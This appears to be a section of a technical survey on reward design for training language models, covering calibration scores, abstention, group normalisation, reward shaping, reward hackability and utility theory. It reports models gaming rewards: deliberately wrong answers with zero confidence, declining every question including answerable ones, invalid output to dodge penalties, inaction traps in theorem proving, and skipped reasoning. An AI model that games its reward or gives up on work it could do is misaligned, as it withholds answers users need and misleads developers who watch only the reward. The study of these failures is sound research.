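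Before multiplying a negative outcome by a factor, a developer can therefore ask whether lowering that factor reduces the harm or only the recorded penalty. Lowering stated confidence reduces the harm, as lowering position size does, because a user who reads that an answer is only 20% likely to be right will probably check it. Lowering the soundness of the reasoning reduces only the penalty, since a wrong answer is no less harmful when its reasoning is also bad.

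### Stated confidence

Even for confidence, a plain product gives the wrong incentive. Let c be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1, and p its chance of being right. If the reward is c times an outcome of +1 or −1, then

E[R] = pc − (1 − p)c = c(2p − 1)

This is linear in c, so the best confidence to report is always the lowest or highest possible value. A model that is right 60% of the time does best by reporting complete certainty, and one that is right 40% of the time does best by reporting zero confidence.

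A squared-error score, known as the Brier score, fixes this. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward be −(c − y)². The expected reward is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

and its derivative with respect to c is 2(p − c). Raising c helps as long as it is below p and hurts once it is above, so the best report is c = p. Scores with this property are called proper. The logarithmic score in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which pays log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is another.

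*SanSi* (2026) gets a similar result by subtraction. Its model assigns probabilities to several options and samples one. The reward is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. On average, the update follows the gradient of the Brier score. This works only because the model samples its answer from those same probabilities. If confidence were a separate number, subtracting it would teach the model to state 0.

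But a model can also escape the loss under a proper score, by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is right. This is −0.21 when p is 0.3, but 0, the best possible score, when p is 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this escape by adding a reward for correctness:

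R = y − (c − y)²

If a model has probability p of being correct and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with this reward on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. In mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy was again almost unchanged.

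The comparison slightly favors the method, because the other model was not trained to state its confidence. A separate network trained to predict whether that model's answers were right had an error of 0.07 on the first task and 0.10 in mathematics. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model trained on the first task still had a calibration error of 0.21, though that was less than half the 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone.

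### Giving up on hard questions

The correctness reward has to be large enough relative to the penalty on confidence errors. If the squared error has a weight of k, a model that answers honestly and reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. This never happens with k = 1, but with k = 2 it happens when p is below 50%, and the model then does better to answer wrongly on purpose with zero confidence, which scores 0.

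Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model. Here is its accuracy, in percent, on a version of the same question set, split by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and squared error, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
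| Correctness and squared error, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With k = 2, accuracy was 16% lower on easy questions, 45% lower on medium ones and 54% lower on hard ones than with training on correctness alone. Late in training, models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log score did more damage because its threshold is higher, about 65%.

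This is closely related to penalty evasion, and it is clearer evidence than the stock-picking experiment that a model can learn to give up selectively where it is likely to fail. But the incentive does not always have this effect. With k = 2, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another, although the model solved only about 32% of the hard problems in the second set. Tan and colleagues do not establish why the results differed.

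Scaling down the log score and limiting how close the confidence can get to 0 or 1 can make the score safe. A version with a weight of about 0.19 did not reduce accuracy.

### Declining to answer

A developer may prefer to let the model decline. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ and declining 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the probability p of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold at which a signed product starts to favour quality. But a model that declines tells the user that it doesn't know, whereas one that lowers its quality score to shrink the penalty still gives a wrong answer.

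In theory the developer can set the threshold by choosing λ, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training on this rule can produce a model that declines every question, including ones it can answer.

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, and λ is 3. Answering earns an average of 0.8 on the first half and −2.6 on the second. The best policy answers only the first half and earns 0.4 overall. But answering everything earns −0.9 and declining everything earns 0, so a model that starts by answering everything can improve a lot just by answering fewer questions.

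Whether it then recovers depends on the gradient. Let σ(v) be the probability that the model answers, where v is a number that training adjusts. For a single question, the update to v is proportional to

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [expected reward for answering − β(v − v₀)]

The last term comes from the usual penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model, where v was v₀. The factor in front multiplies both the reward for answering and the pull back towards the original model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both become weak once the model rarely answers.

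If every question had its own v, this would do little harm, since the update would still favour answering wherever answering is the better choice. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so large losses on hard questions can make it less likely to answer easy ones. According to Che and colleagues, the collapse they analyse happens only if parameters are shared in this way, answering every question in the training set loses on average, and the model sometimes declines to answer during training.

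They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with short factual questions, using a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering everything would lose. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000, so it was the training signal from the hard questions that had made the model abstain on the easy ones.

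A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though its average probability of answering was still only 0.65. Throughout such a collapse, the average reward rises towards 0, so a developer who watches only the reward sees what looks like steady improvement.

### Group normalisation and the abstention threshold

These runs did not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, and this can cancel the effect of the chosen penalty λ. In a group of eight with one answer and seven refusals, the answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of λ. When answers are this rare, training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if a penalty of 4.5 was meant to set the threshold at 82%.

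He, He and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* when they tried to make the threshold adjustable. The user states a target accuracy t in the prompt, and the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which makes the threshold exactly t. An earlier method trained a model on this reward with GRPO, but the model ignored the target. They found that most groups contained only one or two different reward values, so the size of the penalty rarely affected the advantages.

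Their method subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. This exposes the model to penalties as large as 9 at a target of 90%, so they also multiply all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)ᵇ and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. The factor is positive and the same for right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so it doesn't change the threshold.

As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was about 9 points short of the highest target, but the model did not collapse. When the researchers restored the division, the model again declined about equally often at every target.

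This success is consistent with the collapse. When targets are low, answering raises the expected reward on most questions, so the training set as a whole probably did not penalize answering the way the other experiment's did.

### Moving the decision out of training

Che and colleagues propose a different repair. The model must answer every question during training and report its confidence, and the decision to decline comes only at deployment, when a program withholds answers whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). The training reward is

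αy + 1 − (c − y)²

Apart from the constant 1, this is the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a weight α on correctness. They recommend an α above 1. At α = 1, the expected reward for honest reports is p² plus a constant, which is flat at p = 0, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no incentive to start improving. This may matter little in practice, since models Tan and colleagues trained with equal weights stayed about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone.

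With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence was above the threshold on 78% to 81% of the questions it could reliably answer, up from 47% before training. Overall accuracy also rose from 43% to 69%. But a small linear classifier estimated the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment does not show that the model could state its confidence in words.

Confidence reports and direct refusals performed about equally well in the one comparison between them. He and colleagues applied a confidence threshold to a model trained with the equal-weight reward and compared it with their own direct-refusal method. They measured how useful the answers were across all targets t, scoring a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t. At 4 billion parameters, the thresholded model averaged 0.235 and their method 0.214. At 30 billion, the thresholded model averaged 0.236 and their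 method 0.261.

### Zero as an exit

A score of 0 can also create an unintended incentive to give invalid answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and anything the checker can't read scores 0. A model that is right 30% of the time averages −0.4 if it answers in the required format and 0 if it breaks the format. The incentive is the same as for declining, but the user gets garbled text instead of an admission that the model doesn't know.

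Group normalisation strengthens the incentive to give unreadable answers on the problems where the model does worst. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two unreadable ones, each unreadable answer has an advantage of 0.30. If the two right answers were wrong instead, that advantage would be 1.73, the same as for a single right answer in a group with three wrong ones.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, compared scores of −1 and 0 for invalid output. Their models turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A valid diagram earns the average of three quality scores between 0 and 1, for following the rules of the notation, being easy to read and matching the description. The table shows the results for 105 test descriptions, with quality averaged over the valid diagrams:

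| Model | Score for invalid output | Valid | Rules | Readability | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |

Invalid output scored 0, and neither model learned to produce it. Even a poor diagram earned more than 0, so invalid output had no advantage. The experiment therefore does not test whether a model will produce invalid output to avoid a lower score, which is possible only if honest attempts can score below invalid ones.

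A different problem did appear when invalid output scored 0, with Qwen drawing nearly the same simple diagram for every description. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty for invalid output preserves variety, because a model must handle many different processes to keep its diagrams valid. They say the penalty made no difference for Llama because it rarely produced invalid output in the first place. But before reinforcement learning, only 36 of Llama's 105 diagrams were valid, compared with 78 of Qwen's.

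With invalid output counted as 0, the simple diagram averaged about 0.75 on the test, slightly less than the 0.76 that the model trained with the penalty would have earned. Training without the penalty seems to have got stuck on the simple diagram, perhaps because it pushed harder on small differences in quality. If three valid diagrams score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 and a fourth is invalid, the advantages of the best and worst valid ones differ by 0.31 when invalid output scores 0, but only by 0.13 when it scores −1.

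### When doing nothing is the best policy

An agent can also reduce its loss to zero by not acting. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) propose penalising bad steps that a program can detect while still rewarding the outcome. To test the penalty alone, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, penalising every proof step that caused an error and giving no reward for finishing a proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs.

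When success earns no reward, the abstention threshold rises to 100%, so any risk of error makes abstaining better than trying. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

Some positive reward is not always enough to prevent collapse. With added credit for verified progress in the proof, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third solved every problem. Signals without any penalty kept the model working in every run. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting also led to collapse, because the easiest way to follow them was to avoid the risky actions that customers needed.

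### Scoring invalid answers

An invalid answer must score no higher than the lowest-scoring honest failure. For example, if a wrong answer scores −1 plus half its process score, honest failures range from −1 to −0.5. An invalid answer at −0.8 would still score higher than the most careless of these, so it should score −1 or slightly less.

The same applies to empty responses, timeouts and responses cut off at the length limit, which a training program might score as 0 by default. The cosine reward followed this rule for responses that reached the length limit, scoring them −10, as low as the worst wrong answer. If the developer wants the model to be able to decline, a refusal needs its own recognisable form, so that the checker doesn't count broken output as one.

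Under a signed product, a model can still avoid the penalty for a wrong answer if invalid output scores −1. A valid but wrong answer with a process score of 0 earns 0, so the model can keep the format valid and make its reasoning worthless.

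## What reward-shaping and utility theory guarantee

Several of the failures described so far began with a sensible-looking change to a reward, such as adding a bonus or multiplying by a score, that changed which behaviour earned the most reward. Reward-shaping theory identifies which of these changes leave the best behaviour the same. Utility theory, from decision analysis, identifies what preferences a person must have for a sum or a product to represent them.

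### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how these rewards can keep the learner from reaching the goal, using the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions. Each move costs 1, and reaching the goal from the last position earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back costs 1, so the rider does best by going back and forth forever. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle also failed to head for the goal, and circled its starting point instead, when they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away.

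Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

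where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the potentials are, the same policies are optimal with the extra reward as without it. On the bicycle's line, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back. A round trip costs 2 again, as it did before the shaping.

The proof rests on cancellation. With γ = 1, a solution of three steps earns a total extra reward of

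[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the prompt and s₃ is the finished response. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at the prompt. With a smaller γ, the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), which is still −Φ(s₀) when Φ(s₃) is zero. For tasks of finite length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives only one requirement on the potential, that it be zero at the end.

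Here are two invented solutions, with a process score as the potential of each unfinished state:

| Solution | Potentials from prompt to end | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Careless | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The careful solution earns credit early and loses all of it at the end. Shaping changes when the learner receives feedback, but not a solution's total reward. Klassen notes that the extra reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

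This kind of shaping has no effect in standard GRPO, which gives each attempt a single reward. Every attempt in the group would receive the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean would remove it. Shaping can only help an algorithm that uses the rewards of individual steps or tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes such a use, in which the potential comes from a model of response length. It recommends keeping that model fixed during training, whereas *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the guarantee survives a changing potential. The two are compatible as long as the same value of each potential is added and later subtracted. If Φ(s₁) is 0.7 when the program scores step 1 but 0.6 when it scores step 2, the attempt keeps an extra 0.1.

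### Why a quality bonus falls outside the theorem

An ordinary quality bonus of wq amounts to giving the finished response a potential of wq instead of zero. The total then differs between attempts, as the developer intends, so that careful attempts receive more reward. A process score used as a proper potential can't create this difference. It can help a model find correct answers sooner, but a developer who values sound reasoning for its own sake has to change the objective and give up the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best. Bonuses given at every step are riskier because they can favour longer attempts.

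*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless presents a bonus for reasoning quality as potential-based. Its derivation gives the prompt a potential of zero and adds up the differences in potential, which leaves the bonus on the final response. The classical theorem requires zero potential at the end, but this bonus varies from response to response, so the theorem does not apply. Two correct answers that would otherwise tie no longer do if their bonuses are 0.9 and 0.2.

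Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an addition to the reward is not a difference of potentials, the designer needs to know more about the task to rule out that it makes a worse policy optimal. A small bonus can be harmless in a particular case, but the designer has to show it for that case.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also safe, because it multiplies every policy's average reward by the same number. A process score differs between policies, so multiplying by it can change their order, as the signed product does when it ranks careless work above careful work.

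A positive factor that depends only on the prompt can't change which response to that prompt is best, but it changes how much weight that prompt gets relative to others when they share the model's parameters.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy, the reward used in training, can mislead. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's average total reward under the true objective and under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

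J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms of equal value. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a plan with a higher proxy reward never cleans fewer rooms, and the pair is unhackable. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms, and the pair is hackable.

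Two invented policies show that the signed product is hackable. Successes score 1 and failures −1, and each policy's quality is the same whether it succeeds or fails:

| Policy | Success rate | q | Outcome alone | Outcome + 0.5q | Signed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 35% | 0.9 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| Careless | 30% | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.08 |

The product favours the careless policy, which is worse whether the developer cares only about results or about quality too. If both policies succeeded 30% of the time, the careless one would be worse only for a developer who also cares about quality. If the developer cared only about results, the definition would not count this pair of policies as evidence of hackability. Penalty evasion is therefore reward hacking in this sense only if it lowers the success rate or if quality matters in itself.

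However, the definition is too strict to help us choose between formulas. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose a third policy is worth as much as a 30% chance of the best policy, and otherwise the worst, under one reward, but as much as a 70% chance under the other. A 50% chance is then better than the third policy under the first reward and worse under the second, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result differently for policies that can't remember a coin toss. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

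Potential-based shaping and positive scaling pass this test because they preserve the whole ranking of policies. Gates, products and sums fail it. For example, under the gated bonus r + 0.5rq, with r = 1 for success and r = 0 for failure, a policy with a 60% success rate and q = 0.1 averages 0.63, less than the 0.725 averaged by a policy with a 50% success rate and q = 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and suggest weighting each misranked pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it. The signed product would probably do badly on that measure. On prompts the model usually fails, any small drop in quality raises the reward if it reduces successes only slightly, so training doesn't have to discover an unusual strategy. To hack the reward under a gate, the model has to find a way to trade accuracy for more polish in the answers it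 gets right.

### Preferences that justify a sum or a product

Decision analysts also combine several attributes of an outcome into one number, called its utility. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) explains that a preferred outcome has a higher utility, and that among uncertain options the preferred one has the highest average utility. In the book manuscript *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, Raiffa and Keeney (1975) establish a person's preferences first and derive the formula from them. Keeney did this with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date. He checked that her preferences met certain conditions before he chose a formula.

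The central condition is utility independence. Applied to rewards, quality is utility independent of the outcome if a person's preferences among gambles over quality, with the outcome held fixed, are the same whatever that outcome is. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture notes on the book, writes this condition in a form equivalent to

u(r, q) = g(r) + h(r) × u(r₀, q), with h(r) > 0

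where r₀ is any fixed outcome. The multiplier h can make quality matter more after one outcome than after another, but it must stay positive. A negative h would turn the preference upside down.

If the outcome is also utility independent of quality, and both run from 0 to 1, the utility function has to be

u = Ar + Bq + Crq

with A and B positive and A + B + C = 1. If C is zero, the function is additive. Otherwise analysts call it multiplicative, because with k = C/(AB) it can take the form 1 + ku = (1 + kAr)(1 + kBq). Even the multiplicative function gives each attribute some value of its own, unlike the plain product rq.

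In this formula a unit of quality is worth B after a failure and B + C after a success. Here are the coefficients for several rewards from earlier sections, with r = 1 for success and 0 for failure, scaled to add up to 1:

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, r + 0.5q | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Soft gate of Barrios and Jin | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| Gated bonus, r + 0.5rq | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
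| Product, failure = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed product, failure = −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The sum and the soft gate meet the conditions. The gated bonus and the product with failures at 0 are borderline and suit someone who doesn't care about quality after a failure. Only the signed product has a negative coefficient.

A developer can find out whether to add by comparing two gambles. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines the independence behind the additive form through indifference between special pairs of gambles. With two attributes, each gamble has a 50% chance of either result, and the second swaps the levels of one attribute. The values below use the four attempts from the first section, with failures at −1:

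| Gamble | Sum | Gate | Signed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success or careless failure | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Careless success or careful failure | 0.275 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

A developer who is indifferent between the gambles should add the scores. One who prefers the first treats outcome and quality as complements, and so has a reason to include a product term. The gate and the signed product both favour the first gamble, so this test can't distinguish them, but the developer can do so by deciding how a careful failure compares with a careless one.

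### When a preference reverses

*Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) studies a weaker condition that lets h be zero or negative, so the preference over one attribute can reverse with the level of another. The signed product satisfies this condition with h(r) = r. It represents the preferences of someone who prefers higher quality after a success, prefers lower quality after a failure, and is indifferent to quality when the outcome is zero.

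Some preferences reverse like this. An investor, for example, prefers a larger position when an investment gains and a smaller one when it loses. A similar reversal is plausible for reasoning if the process score measures polish, because a persuasive wrong answer may mislead people more than an obviously sloppy one. It is much less plausible if the score measures whether the evidence supports the reasoning. A model can also warn users more directly by stating low confidence than by reasoning sloppily. Developers who prefer careful failures to careless ones should not use a signed product as the reward.

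Fishburn and Keeney also prove that if a utility function in one of the forms they derive has no upper or lower limit, then either some preference reverses or the function is additive. This matters for raw reward-model scores, which can be very negative. For example, the reward r + q + 0.5rq, where r is the score and q is quality, includes a separate bonus for quality. An extra unit of quality changes the reward by 1 + 0.5r, which is negative when r is below −2. A larger bonus would only move the reversal to a lower score. Passing r through a sigmoid first removes the reversal, because the sigmoid's output is always positive.

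The asymmetric rule from the stock-picking experiment avoids the reversal without limiting r, but it makes the outcome no longer utility independent of quality. Preferences among risky stocks now depend on how well the model reasons, which is the side effect on risk described earlier.

### Optimal policies and limited training

If a problem has a correct answer and a sound way to reach it, a policy that always produces that solution with a process score of 1 is optimal under all four rewards (outcome only, sum, gate and signed product), so a theorem about optimal policies would not expose a flaw in the signed product. The signed product does damage because the model can't yet find the solution, and training compares the attempts it does produce, most of which may be failures.

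Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of imperfect policies too, but it can change the speed of learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by steering exploration away from productive states. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. For several algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting from different value estimates. A misleading potential is therefore like a bad initial estimate, which a learner can correct only if training lasts long enough.

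Utility theory assumes that the decision maker maximises average utility, but GRPO does not quite do this. Under the theory, the gap between a small loss and a large one determines how much risk a person will accept. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can erase that gap, as it did when the penalties meant to set models' target accuracy failed to do so. A reward that exactly represents the developer's preferences can therefore still train behaviour that doesn't match them.

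## Sign-aware multipliers and other repairs

The most direct way to stop a signed product from penalising careful failures is to use a sign-aware multiplier, which rises with quality when the outcome is positive but not when the outcome is negative. The same problem arose much earlier in finance, because one of the field's standard measures is a signed product.

### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio scores an investment fund by

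S = excess return / volatility

The excess return is the fund's return minus that of a risk-free investment, such as three-month government bills, and the volatility is the standard deviation of the excess return. Dividing by volatility amounts to multiplying by a steadiness score. Among funds with the same excess return, the steadiest ranks first if that return is positive and last if it is negative.

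Israelsen (2005), in *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio*, proposed changing the denominator to correct the rankings in bad periods. CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) describes a correction of this kind, which raises the volatility to the power of the excess return divided by its own absolute value. That exponent is 1 for a gain, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and −1 for a loss, which turns the division into a multiplication. Here are both measures for four invented funds:

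| Fund | Excess return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5% | 10% | −0.50 | −0.005 |
| B | −8% | 20% | −0.40 | −0.016 |
| C | −10% | 4% | −2.50 | −0.004 |
| D | −2% | 30% | −0.07 | −0.006 |

Fund B lost more than fund A and was more volatile, yet it has the higher Sharpe ratio. The correction, which multiplies a loss by the fund's volatility, ranks A ahead of B. But it also ranks C first, although C lost the most and D lost the least, because C's very low volatility offsets its very large loss.

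According to the Performance Perspectives Blog, some practitioners see no problem with the original ranking. A reasonable argument for it is that an investor who puts half their money in fund B and the rest in the risk-free investment has an excess return of −4% and a volatility of 10%, which is better than fund A's −5% at the same volatility. The Sharpe ratio therefore ranks the funds correctly for someone who can dilute them this way. This argument doesn't apply to reasoning quality, because a user can't dilute a careless wrong answer to make it as harmless as a careful one.

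The problem with fund C does carry over. If a developer multiplied successes by the process score and divided failures by it, a failure of −1 with a process score of 0.01 would score −100, far lower than a serious failure with careful reasoning would score. So a multiplier for failures needs a limit as well as the right direction. In the stock-picking experiment, the asymmetric rule of Sun and colleagues at most doubles a loss.

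### AdaGuard's multiplier

Kazemi Rad and colleagues limit the multiplier more tightly in AdaGuard, the model described earlier that checks requests against a company's policies. It decides on each policy separately and can reason first or answer directly. If it reasons, an AI judge rates the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the rating Q gives a basic multiplier of

m = 1 + (Q − 3)/4

which runs from 0.5 for the worst reasoning to 1.5 for the best. The training program then multiplies the decision's signed correctness score by

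- m if the decision is right and the model needed to reason to get it right
- min(m, 1) if the decision is right but the model would also have been right without reasoning
- max(2 − m, 1) if the decision is wrong

The lowest correctness score, −1.25, is for reasoning that turned a right decision into a wrong one. The table compares AdaGuard's rule for this case with a plain product and with a reversed multiplier, 2 − m, that has no minimum.

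| Rating | Plain product | Reversed, no minimum | AdaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.625 | −1.875 | −1.875 |
| 2 | −0.938 | −1.563 | −1.563 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 4 | −1.563 | −0.938 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −1.875 | −0.625 | −1.25 |

After a wrong decision, the plain product penalizes the best reasoning three times as much as the worst. The minimum, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues call a clamp, stops the reversed multiplier from halving the penalty when the reasoning is excellent. It also gives every rating from 3 to 5 the same penalty, so the rule discourages poor reasoning but doesn't reward good reasoning over average.

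For a group of four such decisions with ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 1, GRPO would turn the plain products into advantages of −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52, which favours the worst reasoning. With AdaGuard's rule, the first three each get an advantage of 0.58 and the last gets −1.73.

A model can still reduce its penalty by skipping the reasoning when it is likely to be wrong either way. A wrong decision without reasoning scores −0.5 and never reaches the judge, whereas a decision that is wrong both with and without reasoning scores between −0.75 and −1.125. AdaGuard counters this by scoring the choice to reason separately. On a policy that the training labels mark as hard, the model gets −1.5 for skipping the reasoning and 1 for calling the policy hard and reasoning fully. On a policy marked as easy, both choices earn 1, so the incentive to skip remains.

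### Reasoning that wasn't needed

The second clamp, min(m, 1), applies to right decisions. To find out whether reasoning was necessary, the training program also samples a decision without it. If both decisions are right, the reasoning only added time. It could still get a rating of 5 for good writing, and without the clamp that rating would raise its score from 0.8 to 1.2, or from 1 to 1.5. A direct right answer earns 1, so the model would learn to write polished reasoning when it doesn't need any.

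Kazemi Rad and colleagues check the scoring by listing every case with the best and the worst reasoning:

| Case | Base score | Best reasoning | Worst reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning corrected a wrong decision | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Right either way, hard policy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right either way, easy policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Right, no reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, no reasoning | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
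| Wrong either way | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.125 |
| Reasoning spoiled a right decision | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.875 |

Unnecessary reasoning never earns more than a correct direct answer, and it ties only when the policy is hard and the reasoning is rated at least 3. The paper's main text gives a rating scale of 1 to 5, but its appendix gives 0 to 5. The last column matches the formula at a rating of 1. A rating of 0 would make the penalties larger but would not change the comparison with direct answers.

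The two clamps together leave little incentive for excellent reasoning. Raising the rating from 3 (average) to 5 (excellent) increases the score only when the reasoning corrects a wrong decision. Late in training, this happened in about 23% of cases for Gemma4-E4B, the model with the larger gains.

The experiments don't show whether the clamps work. On held-out policies, adding the quality judge to a model already trained with the comparison against direct answers raised F1, a measure that balances missed violations against false alarms, from 78.1 to 80.0. But that run introduced the judge and the clamps together, and no run used the judge with a plain product or with one clamp removed. The judge also increased the share of policies the model reasoned about from 25% to 37%. That increase alone could explain the improvement, since models that reasoned about nearly everything reached about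 80 without the judge.

### Should good reasoning soften a failure?

AdaGuard and the stock-picking rule seem to disagree about whether sound reasoning should reduce the penalty for a bad outcome. Converting AdaGuard's ratings to process scores from 0 to 1, with q = (Q − 1)/4, shows how narrow the disagreement is. The basic multiplier m becomes 0.5 + q, which is exactly what Sun and colleagues use after a gain. The rules differ only after failures:

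| Process score | Stock-picking rule, 2 − q | AdaGuard, max(1.5 − q, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the stock-picking rule, excellent reasoning lowers the penalty by a third compared with average reasoning, and in AdaGuard it does not.

Both rules have a minimum multiplier of 1, but that alone does not prevent softening. The stock-picking rule adds 0.5 to 1.5 − q, the reversed multiplier that Kazemi Rad and colleagues rejected. When every attempt in a group loses the same amount, the extra 0.5 changes every reward equally, so GRPO produces the same advantages with either multiplier. AdaGuard prevents softening because its multiplier is constant above the midpoint.

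Which choice is better depends on how often sound work fails through bad luck. Sun and colleagues describe a return as a part that the reasoning justifies plus random noise. If the noise dominates, a loss is weak evidence against the reasoning, and a high process score after a loss probably means the reasoning was sound. If sound reasoning nearly always succeeds, a high score after a failure is more likely to be the judge's mistake.

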